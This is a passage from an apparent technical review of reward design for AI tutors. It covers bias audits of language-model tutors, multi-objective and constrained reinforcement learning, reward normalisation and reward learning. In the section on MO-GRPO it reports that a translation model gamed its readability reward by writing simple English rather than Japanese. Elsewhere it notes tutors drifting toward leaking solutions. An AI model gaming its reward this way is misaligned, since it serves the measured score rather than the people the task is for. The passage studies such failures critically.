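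Irrelevant details can also lead to arbitrary treatment. Li and colleagues compared students who differed only in characteristics that had no effect on their results. When the program was given two characteristics, the largest difference in such students' chances of getting a particular version averaged 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the scenario. With ten characteristics, that difference averaged 64 to 87 points.

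Li and colleagues also resampled results from past experiments on ASSISTments, an online homework system. In one experiment with 320 students, only 38 came from the quarter with the best past scores, and the version that suited most students was the worse one for them. Giving the program past scores raised this group's homework completion rate by about 4.4 percentage points and lowered the overall rate by less than half a point. The neglected minority here was the strongest students, so a small group isn't necessarily disadvantaged.

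How much this matters in practice depends on how often students need different help. Schmucker (2025) tested learned assistance policies in more than 166,000 live sessions and also examined whether the effects of particular kinds of help varied between students. Some did, but often by too little for a personalised policy to outperform a good policy for everyone. This makes the scenario with opposite needs look less typical, at least for differences in ability, but it doesn't show that language learners and fluent readers need the same help.

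### Low scorers in two experiments with children

Automated tutors may favour stronger students. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* cites a meta-analysis by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, which found automated systems less effective for lower-performing students than for higher-performing ones. Reinforcement learning experiments offer some hints of the opposite. The adaptive Python course produced its largest gains among beginners, and Chung and colleagues found no evidence that students at higher-tier schools gained more.

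Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, taught children in grades 3 to 5 about volume through a story, with an AI guide on the side of the screen. The guide had four moves: a direct hint, a guided prompt, encouragement or a smiley face. It chose between them using eight pieces of information, including the child's score on an eight-question test beforehand and a measure of anxiety about maths. The reward for each child was

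$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\max(0,\ \text{post}_i-\text{pre}_i)-0.013\,h+0.1\,u-8q$$

The sum counts the questions the child got wrong before the lesson but right after it. The guide loses a little for each of the h hints it gives and gains 0.1 for each of the u replies the child marks as helpful. If the child quits, q is 1 and the guide loses 8 points.

No term in the reward mentions a group, but some children can affect it more than others. A child who starts with two right answers can add up to six points for improvement, while a child who starts with seven can add only one. Rewarding average improvement can therefore lead a tutor to focus on children who start behind, if the tutor can help them.

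The results fit this expectation but don't establish it. In the first experiment, the 258 children with the guide improved by an average of 0.84 points, compared with 0.44 for the 68 in the control group. In the second, the 17 children with a fixed version of the guide's policy improved by an average of 0.70 points, while the average score of the 18 in the control group fell by 0.22. Neither difference was statistically significant. Children with the guide who started with scores of 0 to 2 gained more, about 2.0 points in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second.

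Some of that gain was probably luck, because children who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next. The comparison with low scorers in the control group is more informative, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment, which had just seven low scorers with the guide. It was no longer significant after Ruan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

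The control group also had neither the story nor the guide. Ruan and colleagues argue that the guide probably mattered more, since an earlier study of a similar task found no benefit from a story with ordinary hints. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the guide effective. A better test would compare the guide with one that chose among the same four moves at random.

Low scorers aren't a demographic group either. Participants in the second experiment came from areas with significantly different incomes and house prices, and the results followed a similar pattern, which is mildly reassuring. But the experiment can't show whether children from different backgrounds would benefit equally from the same guide.

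### How a neutral rule could disadvantage language learners

A reward can disadvantage a group even if none of its terms refer to that group. For example, EDUARDO's reward halves a student's gain when the tutor's turns are twice the 150-token allowance.

Suppose a student still learning the language gains 0.24 from hints that explain the difficult words, at 300 tokens a turn, and 0.15 from plain hints of 150 tokens (the gains are invented). The longer hints earn a reward of 0.12 and the plain ones earn 0.15, so the tutor learns to give plain hints, and the student loses more than a third of the possible gain. A fluent reader who gains 0.24 from the plain hints loses nothing.

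A judge that prefers short messages could have the same effect. The choice of simulated student could keep the designer from noticing this effect. If the tutor trains only with a student who reads fluently, explaining difficult words never improves the measured gain, so training doesn't teach the tutor to explain them, even without a length penalty. Each of these effects would be a fault in the reward, and a designer could test for them by training with simulated students who read at different levels.

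### An audit of five tutors

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about demographic bias in language-model tutors. It tests five models as tutors: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini. The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B is especially useful because TutorRL-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-7B with the solve-rate reward and conduct penalty described earlier.

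There are 907 questions in mathematics and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. For each question, a tutor holds nine separate conversations with a simulated student. The only planned difference is one detail in the tutor's instructions, which describe the student as female or male, native-born or immigrant, a native speaker of English or of another language, or from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The simulated student always gets the same instructions, which are to act as a struggling and unmotivated student.

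A language model then judges each of the tutor's turns on five points:

- whether it recognises the student's mistake
- whether it gives away the answer
- whether it breaks the problem into steps
- whether it leaves the student with something concrete to do
- whether it corrects mistakes gently

Three researchers checked the judge by labelling 180 turns themselves. Their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

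To compare two groups, Zhao and colleagues subtract one group's score from the other's on each question. They rank these differences by size, ignoring the sign, and add up the ranks that favour each group. The measure of bias is

$$r=\frac{W^+-W^-}{W^++W^-}$$

where W⁺ and W⁻ are the two sums. If differences of +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1 have ranks of 3, 2 and 1, then r is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means that the differences balance out, and Zhao and colleagues treat anything of at least 0.10 in either direction as meaningful.

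The largest gaps involved first language and immigration, mostly in physics, where DeepSeek-R1-70B had an average gap of 0.281 between native English speakers and others. More capable models weren't reliably fairer, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the weakest model, had the fewest gaps above 0.10.

The gap can remain even when the tutor is given only a student's name instead of a description. For LLaMA-3.1-8B in physics, it reached 0.205 between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. The test used only four names, one for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so the gap could partly reflect those particular names.

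### What changed when Qwen became TutorRL

The table shows the average size of the gap across the five teaching behaviours, first for Qwen and then for TutorRL.

| Student characteristic | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.060 → 0.101 | 0.113 → 0.036 | 0.187 → 0.142 |
| Family income | 0.105 → 0.087 | 0.159 → 0.044 | 0.156 → 0.104 |
| First language | 0.069 → 0.144 | 0.114 → 0.177 | 0.081 → 0.137 |
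| Immigration | 0.140 → 0.052 | 0.080 → 0.069 | 0.096 → 0.048 |

Eight of the twelve gaps shrank, and the average gap fell from 0.113 to 0.095, but the gap by first language grew in all three subjects. The changes also differed by behaviour. Averaged over the four characteristics, the gap in the gentleness of corrections in physics fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in recognising mistakes in mathematics rose from 0.102 to 0.165. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training "redistributes rather than removes bias", which is a fair description, though the average gap also fell somewhat.

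These averages don't show which group did better, and the signed results show that this changed between models and subjects. For corrections in physics, the gender gap went from −0.512 in Qwen to +0.203 in TutorRL, so the gender that received gentler corrections from Qwen received blunter ones from TutorRL. TutorRL's gap by first language in recognising mistakes was −0.248 in mathematics but +0.395 in physics, so the group that did better in one subject did worse in the other. The growth in the language gap therefore doesn't mean that training made the tutor consistently worse for language learners.

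A difference isn't always unfair, either. A teacher might break a problem into smaller steps for a student who is learning English, and the benchmark would count that as a gap. To decide whether the gap is worth removing, a school would need to know whether the smaller steps helped the student learn more.

Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. The averages ignore signs, so random differences can't cancel out. Even if a tutor treated two groups alike, random variation in its replies would typically produce an r of about 0.04 in size if all 500 questions showed some difference, and about 0.08 if only 100 did. Running each tutor twice with the same description of the student would show how large a gap can arise without any bias.

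The published confidence intervals are hard to trust. One result for LLaMA-3.1-8B in mathematics and another for GPT-5-mini in physics both have an r of magnitude 0.192, and their intervals are equally wide. But the mathematics set has 907 questions, while GPT-5-mini was tested on only 150 in physics. Six times as many questions would normally make an interval less than half as wide. The width of other intervals also depends almost entirely on the size of r, not on the number of questions.

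### From a changed gap to its cause

Even if every change in the table is real, comparing Qwen with TutorRL doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because training also involved a set of judges, a simulated student and a collection of maths problems. Neither the solve rate nor the conduct penalty refers to a student's background. A reward for asking more questions could have given the tutor more occasions to show a bias it already had. The pattern could also come from the judges' preferences, the responses of the one simulated student or chance in a single training run.

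The evidence points more strongly to the base model. Qwen, which had not been through TutorRL's training, exceeded the 0.10 threshold in seven of the twelve cells, more than any other tutor. Some of its gaps therefore existed before the tutoring reward had any effect. But developers often train general-purpose assistants on human preferences, so an earlier reward could have contributed to those gaps.

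The audit's judge might also hide or exaggerate a gap. It tends to credit tutors for questions they immediately answer themselves. Zhao and colleagues argue that this leniency affects both groups equally and so doesn't alter the comparison. That is true only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups. If the tutor did so more often with immigrant students, the judge would miss part of the difference.

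In another test in the audit, Zhao and colleagues gave the tutor and the simulated student separate descriptions of the student's gender, which could match or conflict. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was larger when the descriptions conflicted. For Qwen in mathematics, it rose from 0.073 to 0.238. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the tutor's handling of demographic information is a major source of bias.

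The result also suggests that the simulated student matters. As an invented example, suppose that describing the student as female shifts a score by +0.15 through the tutor and by −0.08 through the simulated student, and that the two effects add up. When the tutor and the simulated student are given the same description, the effects partly cancel and leave a gap of 0.07. When the descriptions conflict, the gap is 0.23. If only the tutor's description mattered, the gap would be the same size in both cases. The gaps would also be the same size as in this example if the two effects were swapped, so the test can't show which effect is larger. The main comparison avoids this problem by never telling the simulated student its group, though the student's replies could still magnify a small difference in how the tutor begins.

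Researchers could test what the reward contributes by training several copies of Qwen with TutorRL's reward and several others to imitate good tutoring transcripts without any reward. If the language gap grew in all the rewarded copies and in none of the others, the reward-based training would be the likely cause. If the gap varied as much among copies trained the same way as it did between the two groups, chance would be a better explanation. Researchers could then replace the judges in some rewarded copies and the simulated student in others to find out which part of the reward was responsible.

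## Do multi-objective and constrained methods do better?

If a school finds that its AI tutor explains too much, it has to change how the tutor balances students' progress tonight against their later independence. With reward-only training, the school has to change a weight, retrain the tutor and check the result. Multi-objective methods keep a separate score for each aim, so people or the training algorithm can settle the trade-off later.

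Some systems described as multi-objective still learn from a single reward. SmartTutor's designers combined engagement, mastery and suitability in a weighted sum with weights fixed in advance, so the tutor received one scalar reward at each step. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a linear weighting turns a multi-objective problem into an equivalent single-objective one. It therefore helps to sort the methods by when the scores are combined into one number and who decides how to combine them.

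### Learning a set of tutors and choosing later

A program can learn many policies at once by storing a list of score pairs where an ordinary learner would store one number. Suppose a tutoring program is choosing its next move and scores each option on progress tonight and later independence. It has already found two ways to continue the lesson after that move, with invented scores of (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6). A hint adds (0.2, 0.3), an explanation (0.4, 0) and encouragement (0.1, 0.1). The program adds each move's scores to those of each continuation.

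| Next move | Continuing for progress | Continuing for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.9) |
| Explanation | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Encouragement | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.7) |

The hint beats encouragement on both scores under either continuation, so the program drops the two encouragement pairs. It uses the other four to work out the previous move, and repeats this back to the start of the lesson.

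The school can then choose among the remaining options. If it wants at least 0.5 on both scores, it picks (0.5, 0.6). No weighted sum would pick that option, for the same reason that none picked the mixed lesson policy earlier, but the school can still choose it because the scores were kept separate.

A school can also rank its objectives and set thresholds. For example, it could put independence first but count it only up to 0.5, then use progress to break ties. If each option is written as (progress, independence), then (0.5, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9) both reach the threshold, and the school chooses the first because it offers more progress. This rule doesn't need an exchange rate between the objectives, but it can be very sensitive to the threshold. The school would make the same choice with a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.61 it would switch to (0.3, 0.9) and give up two fifths of the progress.

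The choice doesn't have to be permanent. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that Harland and colleagues built in 2023. It learns a set of policies and watches how its user reacts. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate.

The main obstacle is the size of the lists, which grow with every move and every objective. A language-model tutor can't store one for each possible conversation.

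### Policies that take the weights as an input

An approach that takes less computation is to train one policy that receives the weights along with the state. In each training session, the program draws weights at random and uses them to calculate the policy's reward. A teacher could later set the weight on independence to 0.7 and get a tutor suited to that weight without more training. Vamplew and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues that does this for three qualities of text summaries.

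This only works if the policy learns to respond to the weights, and sometimes it doesn't. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, tried to build an adjustable trade-off into a program that predicts which students are at risk of failing a course. A reinforcement learning agent selects 20 pieces of information about each student, such as assessment results and clicks on course pages, from which a classifier makes the prediction. Another network predicts the student's gender, age, home region and education from the classifier's internal calculations. The less accurate those predictions are, the higher the system's fairness score.

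The user sets a preference from 0 (accuracy) to 1 (fairness). Another network, called a hypernetwork, turns that preference into parameters, which the system mixes into the agent's own. In one version, it also adjusts the classifier.

Hinkenhuis and colleagues compared the two extreme preference settings, 0 and 1, for both versions and four ways of combining the selected information, using five random seeds. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, differed significantly in only one of the eight comparisons, falling from 0.910 at 0 to 0.906 at 1. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third, so even this result may be luck.

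The preference did not significantly affect the largest gap in error rates between demographic groups in any of the eight comparisons. In one, the average gap rose from 0.132 to 0.163 when the preference moved towards fairness.

Hinkenhuis and colleagues suggest that one objective dominated training or that too little of the training signal reached the hypernetwork. They also think it was probably a mistake to use one learning rate for every part of the system, because guessing a student's gender is much easier than learning how to adjust another network. Another weakness of the design is that making demographic details hard to guess doesn't ensure that the classifier makes mistakes equally often for each group.

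This failure shows that a developer can't assume an adjustable setting does what it is meant to do. Anyone selling a tutor with a slider for independence would need to demonstrate that moving the slider changes how the tutor teaches. Conditioning on weights could still work, since this was only one design, and it was for a predictor rather than a tutor.

### Computing a weight that puts one value first

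A designer who already knows that one value should take priority may be able to calculate a weight that guarantees it. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called ethical embedding. The method first describes a moral value by listing forbidden and required actions and rating how praiseworthy each action is. The agent loses a point of ethical reward whenever it breaks a rule and gains up to one point for a praiseworthy action.

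In their example, an agent finds litter blocking its way to work. It can throw the litter aside, which may hit a passer-by, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Its individual reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the passer-by and 1 for using the bin.

The method then finds every policy that is best under some positive weights. This game has three.

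| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 |
| Avoid hitting the passer-by | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| Take the litter to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The algorithm picks out the two policies with the highest ethical returns and finds the ethical weight w at which the better one starts to win:

$$0.59+0.24w > 1.43+0.12w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w>7$$

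It adds a small margin, so the final reward is the individual reward plus 7.1 times the ethical reward. An ordinary learning algorithm trained on this reward for 5,000 rounds learned to use the bin.

Skalse and Abate's theorem, discussed earlier, implies that a single Markov reward generally can't rank all policies by strict priority. Ethical embedding avoids this limit because its reward only has to give the best policy the highest return. It also avoids the problem of policies that no weights can select, since a large enough ethical weight always selects the policy with the highest ethical return.

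The guarantee holds only if the environment has a finite number of states and actions, the rules don't contradict one another, and some policy never breaks a rule and earns as much praise as any policy could. The last condition might fail if a tutor could sometimes help a student only by breaking a promise to the student's parents. The guarantee also covers only agents that learn the optimal policy.

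The weight of 7 reflects the scale of the individual rewards rather than a judgement about how much civility is worth. If the designer doubled those rewards, the threshold would rise to 14 with no change in anyone's values. A weight that works in one environment may therefore fail in another. Calculating a new one requires finding the best policies again, which is feasible for a small game but not for open-ended tutoring dialogues.

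*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several values. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle balances safety, comfort and achievement (its individual objective), and its behaviour depends on how the designer ranks them. The agent in both projects learns from an ordinary scalar reward, so ethical embedding is more a method for finding a good scalar reward than an alternative to one.

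### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the school name an acceptable level of a harm without pricing it. The tutor maximises its expected return J_R while keeping an expected cost J_C, such as the share of dialogues in which it leaks the solution, no higher than a limit d. The Lagrangian method turns this into a reward with an adjustable price μ, called a multiplier:

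$$L(\pi,\mu)=J_R(\pi)-\mu\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The tutor adjusts its policy to increase L, and the algorithm then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the tutor exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. Suppose the limit is 5%, η is 5, and the tutor leaks in 45% of dialogues when μ is 0 and in 15% when μ is 2 (again, invented figures). The multiplier then changes as follows:

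$$\mu=0+5\,(0.45-0.05)=2.0$$
$$\mu=2.0+5\,(0.15-0.05)=2.5$$

If the tutor leaks in exactly 5% of dialogues at this price, the multiplier stays at 2.5.

The finished tutor maximises a weighted sum, as TutorRL did. But the school chose the leak rate and the algorithm found the weight, whereas TutorRL's designers chose six values of λ and had to train a tutor with each one to find its leak rate. If the problems became harder and leaking earned more reward, continued training would raise the weight automatically.

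The method can be unstable when behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose leaking the solution always earns 1 and withholding it earns 0.3. The tutor leaks every time if the multiplier is below 0.7 and never if it is above. The multiplier may keep crossing 0.7, which would make the tutor switch between always leaking and never leaking. A tutor could use its full allowance by leaking to one student in 20 at random, but few teachers would want a tutor that did this.

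A limit on an average can also hide unfairness. A tutor that leaks in 5% of its dialogues overall might leak in 25% of its dialogues with a fifth of the students and in none with the rest. The school could set a separate limit for each group if it has enough data to estimate each group's rate. SmartTutor's filter was stricter in one respect, because it blocked a move before the tutor could make it instead of penalizing the tutor afterwards.

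Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue in their 2022 article that constraints can't express a ranking of objectives like theirs. But a designer who knew the highest achievable ethical return could get the same result by requiring at least that return and maximising individual reward subject to that constraint.

### Combining reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train a separate reward model for each quality they want. Vamplew and colleagues describe a project by Wu and colleagues that scores factual accuracy, relevance and completeness separately and combines the scores linearly. With fixed weights, the language model still learns from a scalar reward, though the separate scores make it easier to see which quality is lacking. A 2024 system by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues covers 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, and varies the trade-off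 between them with the context, so safety could count for more in a medical question than in a request for a joke.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, uses the Lagrangian approach. One model scores how helpful an answer is, and another scores how harmful it is. The algorithm increases the penalty for harm while the average harm score is above a limit.

Rewarded Soups, a method by Ramé and colleagues, postpones the trade-off until after training. Developers start with one pre-trained model, make a copy for each objective and train each copy on its own reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

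$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

If a parameter is 1.0 in the first copy and 2.0 in the second, averaging them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 1.3. Two training runs therefore provide a continuous range of models, and changing the averaging weights takes no further training. Ramé and colleagues proposed this because training a full set of policies may be impractical for very large models.

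However, averaging two copies' parameters doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. If one copy of a tutoring model learns to hand over solutions and the other learns to withhold all help, a model halfway between them may not give good hints, since neither copy was trained to give them. The method seems more promising for qualities such as brevity and warmth, which a single answer can combine.

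### Why the reward with the widest spread tends to win

The weights in a weighted sum of rewards may not reflect how much each reward affects training. Suppose a judge rates four dialogues for correctness, as 0 or 1, and for warmth, from 0 to 10. The designer normalises each set of ratings by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

| Dialogue | Correctness | Warmth | Plain average | Sum after normalising |
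|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | −0.55 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.34 |

The plain average gives correctness and warmth the same weight, but the resulting ranking follows warmth alone, with both incorrect dialogues on top. After normalising, the highest-scoring dialogue is B, which is correct and fairly warm. D is incorrect but still gets a positive score, so normalising gives correctness more influence without making it a requirement.

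Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general formula for this effect. They study GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the training signal A is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\cdots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

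where each σ is the standard deviation of one of the K rewards. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Normalising each reward before adding them raises the first correlation and lowers the second to about 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated training under ordinary GRPO. A Llama model trained this way learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. A separate judge preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalised. Two other models improved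 on the judge's measure even with ordinary GRPO, so a dominant reward isn't always this harmful. In another experiment, *Two is better than one (2026)* found that one reward's effect on training was about ten times the other's before normalising.

Adding rewards together before normalising them also discards information. Suppose a tutor writes two replies that should each be accurate and free of leaks, and the worse reply meets neither standard. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO gives the replies signals of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better one meets one standard or both. Normalising each reward before adding them doubles the signals to 1.41 and −1.41 when the better reply meets both. The paper's method, also called GDPO, does this and then rescales the totals across a batch of prompts. On a set of competition maths problems, it improved accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO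 for one small model while keeping more of its answers short.

Normalising doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. They had more success with a gate, which gives the model credit for the easy objective only after it reaches a threshold on the hard one. EDUARDO's gates work similarly. Both methods resemble the ranked objectives described above but still produce a single number.

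Normalising also makes the relative weight of the objectives depend on the group. If four of eight dialogues leak the solution, avoiding a leak raises the normalised score by 2. If only one leaks, avoiding it raises the score by about 3, so the penalty is larger when leaks are rare. This may be helpful, but it is a side effect of normalising and not something a designer chose.

Correlated rewards cause another problem. If two of three rewards always agree, the quality they share counts twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) removes the correlations before applying the weights. But this can reverse a reward's intended effect. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 1 and 0.2, the second reward's effective weight is about −0.45. In the paper's tests with two rewards, the method also did worse than GDPO in training.

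Other researchers try to identify which words earned each reward. If a tutor leaks the solution in one sentence of an otherwise good reply, GDPO applies the penalty to the whole reply. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) direct each reward towards the words it concerns. Their models learned faster on database queries, tool use and instructions with several conditions, but they did not test a tutor.

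### PEARL: eight scores for one tutor

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies normalised rewards to a maths tutor trained with a simulated student. The simulation tracks the student's mastery of each piece of knowledge that a problem requires. The student also has a profile of five traits, including perseverance and attention, which affects whether it attempts an answer, asks for help or goes off topic.

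After each dialogue, a reward model scores the tutor on accuracy, leak control, completeness, cognitive load, guidance, metacognition (encouraging students to reflect on their reasoning), adaptivity and emotional support. An unfinished dialogue gets no credit on any of them. PEARL normalises each score within a group of eight dialogues and averages the results with equal weights, so the tutor still learns from one number per dialogue.

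Before normalising, PEARL rounds each score to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Without this step, two dialogues that scored 0.69 and 0.71 for emotional support would get signals as far apart as two that scored 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding turns both 0.69 and 0.71 into 0.7, but it also pushes 0.59 and 0.61 apart, to 0.5 and 0.7.

PEARL then slightly lowers the score of any dialogue that takes more turns than the shortest complete one in its group, but never by enough to put it below a dialogue with a lower rounded score. The table shows the effect of adding each step, as measured by PEARL's own reward model.

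| Version | Accuracy | Leak control | Metacognition | Average of all eight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.5 | 75.9 | 57.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 87.3 | 74.1 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Normalising each score | 86.6 | 84.7 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Rounding | 88.4 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Turn penalty | 94.0 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

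Reinforcement learning without normalising each score separately raised metacognition by 33 points but slightly lowered leak control. Normalising each score separately raised leak control by more than 10 points, as the theory would predict if scores with a wider spread had been dominating it. Still, normalising added only 2.4 points to the average, while reinforcement learning itself added 7.1. The comparison was also with raw scores, not with carefully tuned weights, so some of the benefit may be that normalising saves designers the work of tuning.

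The small turn penalty had a surprisingly large effect. If two dialogues have the same rounded scores but one takes six turns and the other eight, the penalty lowers the longer one's score from 0.7 to 0.696. Normalising then magnifies this difference until it counts as much as any other, which probably helps explain why dialogues became less than half as long. At the same step, guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6 and adaptivity from 93.9 to 90.7.

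In a separate evaluation, Gemini-3.1-Pro gave PEARL an average of 84.2, compared with 69.1 for the model it started from, and PEARL improved on all eight scores. Chang and colleagues call this evaluator independent, but PEARL's reward model was trained on judgements by Gemini-3-Pro, an earlier model in the same family, so the two Gemini models may well favour similar responses.

Blind comparisons by experienced teachers are better evidence. With ties counted as half a win, PEARL won 66% of comparisons with its starting model, but only 43% with GPT-5.1 and 41% with Gemini-3-Flash. These results reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the treatment of multiple rewards contributed. All the students were simulated, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that higher rewards lead to lasting learning in real students.

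### A tutor with a fairness penalty

PEARL's eight scores don't compare groups of students. Sharma and Kalu (2025), in *Creating AI-Driven Adaptive Systems in Calculus*, describe a tutor whose objective does. It maximises expected reward while limiting the variance between demographic groups' average rewards, using the Lagrangian form:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R(\pi)]-\lambda\,\bigl(\mathrm{Var}_g(R_g(\pi))-\delta\bigr)$$

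Here R_g is the reward for group g and δ is the permitted variance.

This objective can favour making one group worse off without helping the other. Suppose two groups of equal size have average rewards of 10 and 6. The overall average is 8 and the variance is 4, so with λ at 1 and δ at 0 the tutor scores 4. Lowering the first group's average reward to 6 would reduce the variance to 0 and raise the tutor's score to 6. The welfare functions described earlier don't have this flaw.

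Sharma and Kalu report a year-long study of 450 undergraduates at three institutions. At the end, students who used the tutor had an average test score of 84.3, and the control group averaged 72.1. The reported equity gap was 5.2% with the tutor and 18.7% in the control group. These results would be impressive if they were reliable.

However, the article gives the reduction in the gap as 63% in some places and 71% in another. It doesn't explain how students came to be in each group, report the values of λ and δ, or include an appendix it cites. Most importantly, Sharma and Kalu didn't compare the tutor with a version that lacked the fairness penalty, so even if the gap did shrink, better teaching for everyone could have been the cause. The study is therefore very weak evidence that a fairness objective makes a tutor fairer.

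### What is gained if someone still has to choose?

A defender of scalar reward can object that these methods only move the difficult decision, because someone still has to choose the weights, the limit, the order of priority or the finished policy.

| Method or system | What people choose | When they choose it |
|---|---|---|
| SmartTutor's weighted sum, TutorRL | Weights | Before training |
| GDPO, PEARL | Weights on normalised scores | Before training |
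| Ethical embedding | Which value comes first | Before training |
| Safe RLHF, Sharma and Kalu's tutor | A limit | Before training |
| Rewarded Soups, weight-conditioned policies | Weights | After training |
| A learned set of policies | A policy | After training |

The objection is correct, but the form and timing of a decision can matter. As in the earlier examples, people who can't agree on weights can often agree on a limit or choose between finished tutors.

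Separate scores also show problems that an average hides. PEARL's average rose by 7 points in the first stage of reinforcement learning while its leak control got worse. Developers can get this benefit by recording each score, even if they train on the total.

Letting people choose the weights after training raises the question of who should choose them. A student stuck on a fractions problem may put all the weight on getting the answer, even though she wants to learn to solve such problems herself. An agent that changed its policy whenever its user seemed displeased could make the same mistake by apologising for a good hint and then explaining the solution. A teacher could set the weights for her, or she could set them herself at the start of term, but separating the objectives doesn't determine which is right.

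Multi-objective methods don't supply missing objectives either. None of PEARL's eight scores measures whether a student needs less help a month later, so no combination of them would reward the tutor for bringing that about.

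## Can the reward be learned or meta-learned instead of written?

A designer who can't list everything that matters in teaching could try to learn the reward from people. Reward models learn it from judges' comparisons, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain someone's behavior. Both usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

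### Several rewards can explain the same choices

Suppose a student can ask for the full answer, which is worth 1 point to her tonight, or for a hint, which brings understanding worth v points a week later. She multiplies anything a week away by γ. If she is noisily rational, she chooses the hint with probability

$$P(\text{hint})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma v-1)}}$$

A program that sees her choose the hint half the time can infer only that γv = 1. She may value understanding at 2 points and be impatient (γ = 0.5), or value it at 1.11 points and be patient (γ = 0.9).

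Combining several tasks or kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general account of why. For example, if the benefit of a hint took two weeks to arrive, the impatient student would choose the hint 38% of the time and the patient one 48%.

But if the student does turn out to be impatient, the designer still has to decide whether that impatience is a mistake or part of what the student wants. A tutor that keeps her value of 2 points but uses a patient γ of 0.9 would rate the hint at 1.8 and the answer at 1, while a tutor that copies her impatience would rate them equally. The student would make the same choices whether her impatience was a mistake or part of what she wants, so the designer can't tell from them which tutor serves her better.

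Very flexible rewards are harder to learn. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a learner that uses people's judgements to pick a good answer from several candidates. They prove that the learner can succeed reliably only if there is a limit to the number of answer pairs for which the possible rewards allow every pattern of winners. Their theorem assumes one true reward that marks each answer as good or bad, so it doesn't cover judges who disagree.

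### Small errors about people, large errors about their goals

If the program assumes γ is 0.9 when γ is really 0.5, it will infer that understanding is worth 1.11 points to the student instead of 2. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how large such errors can get.

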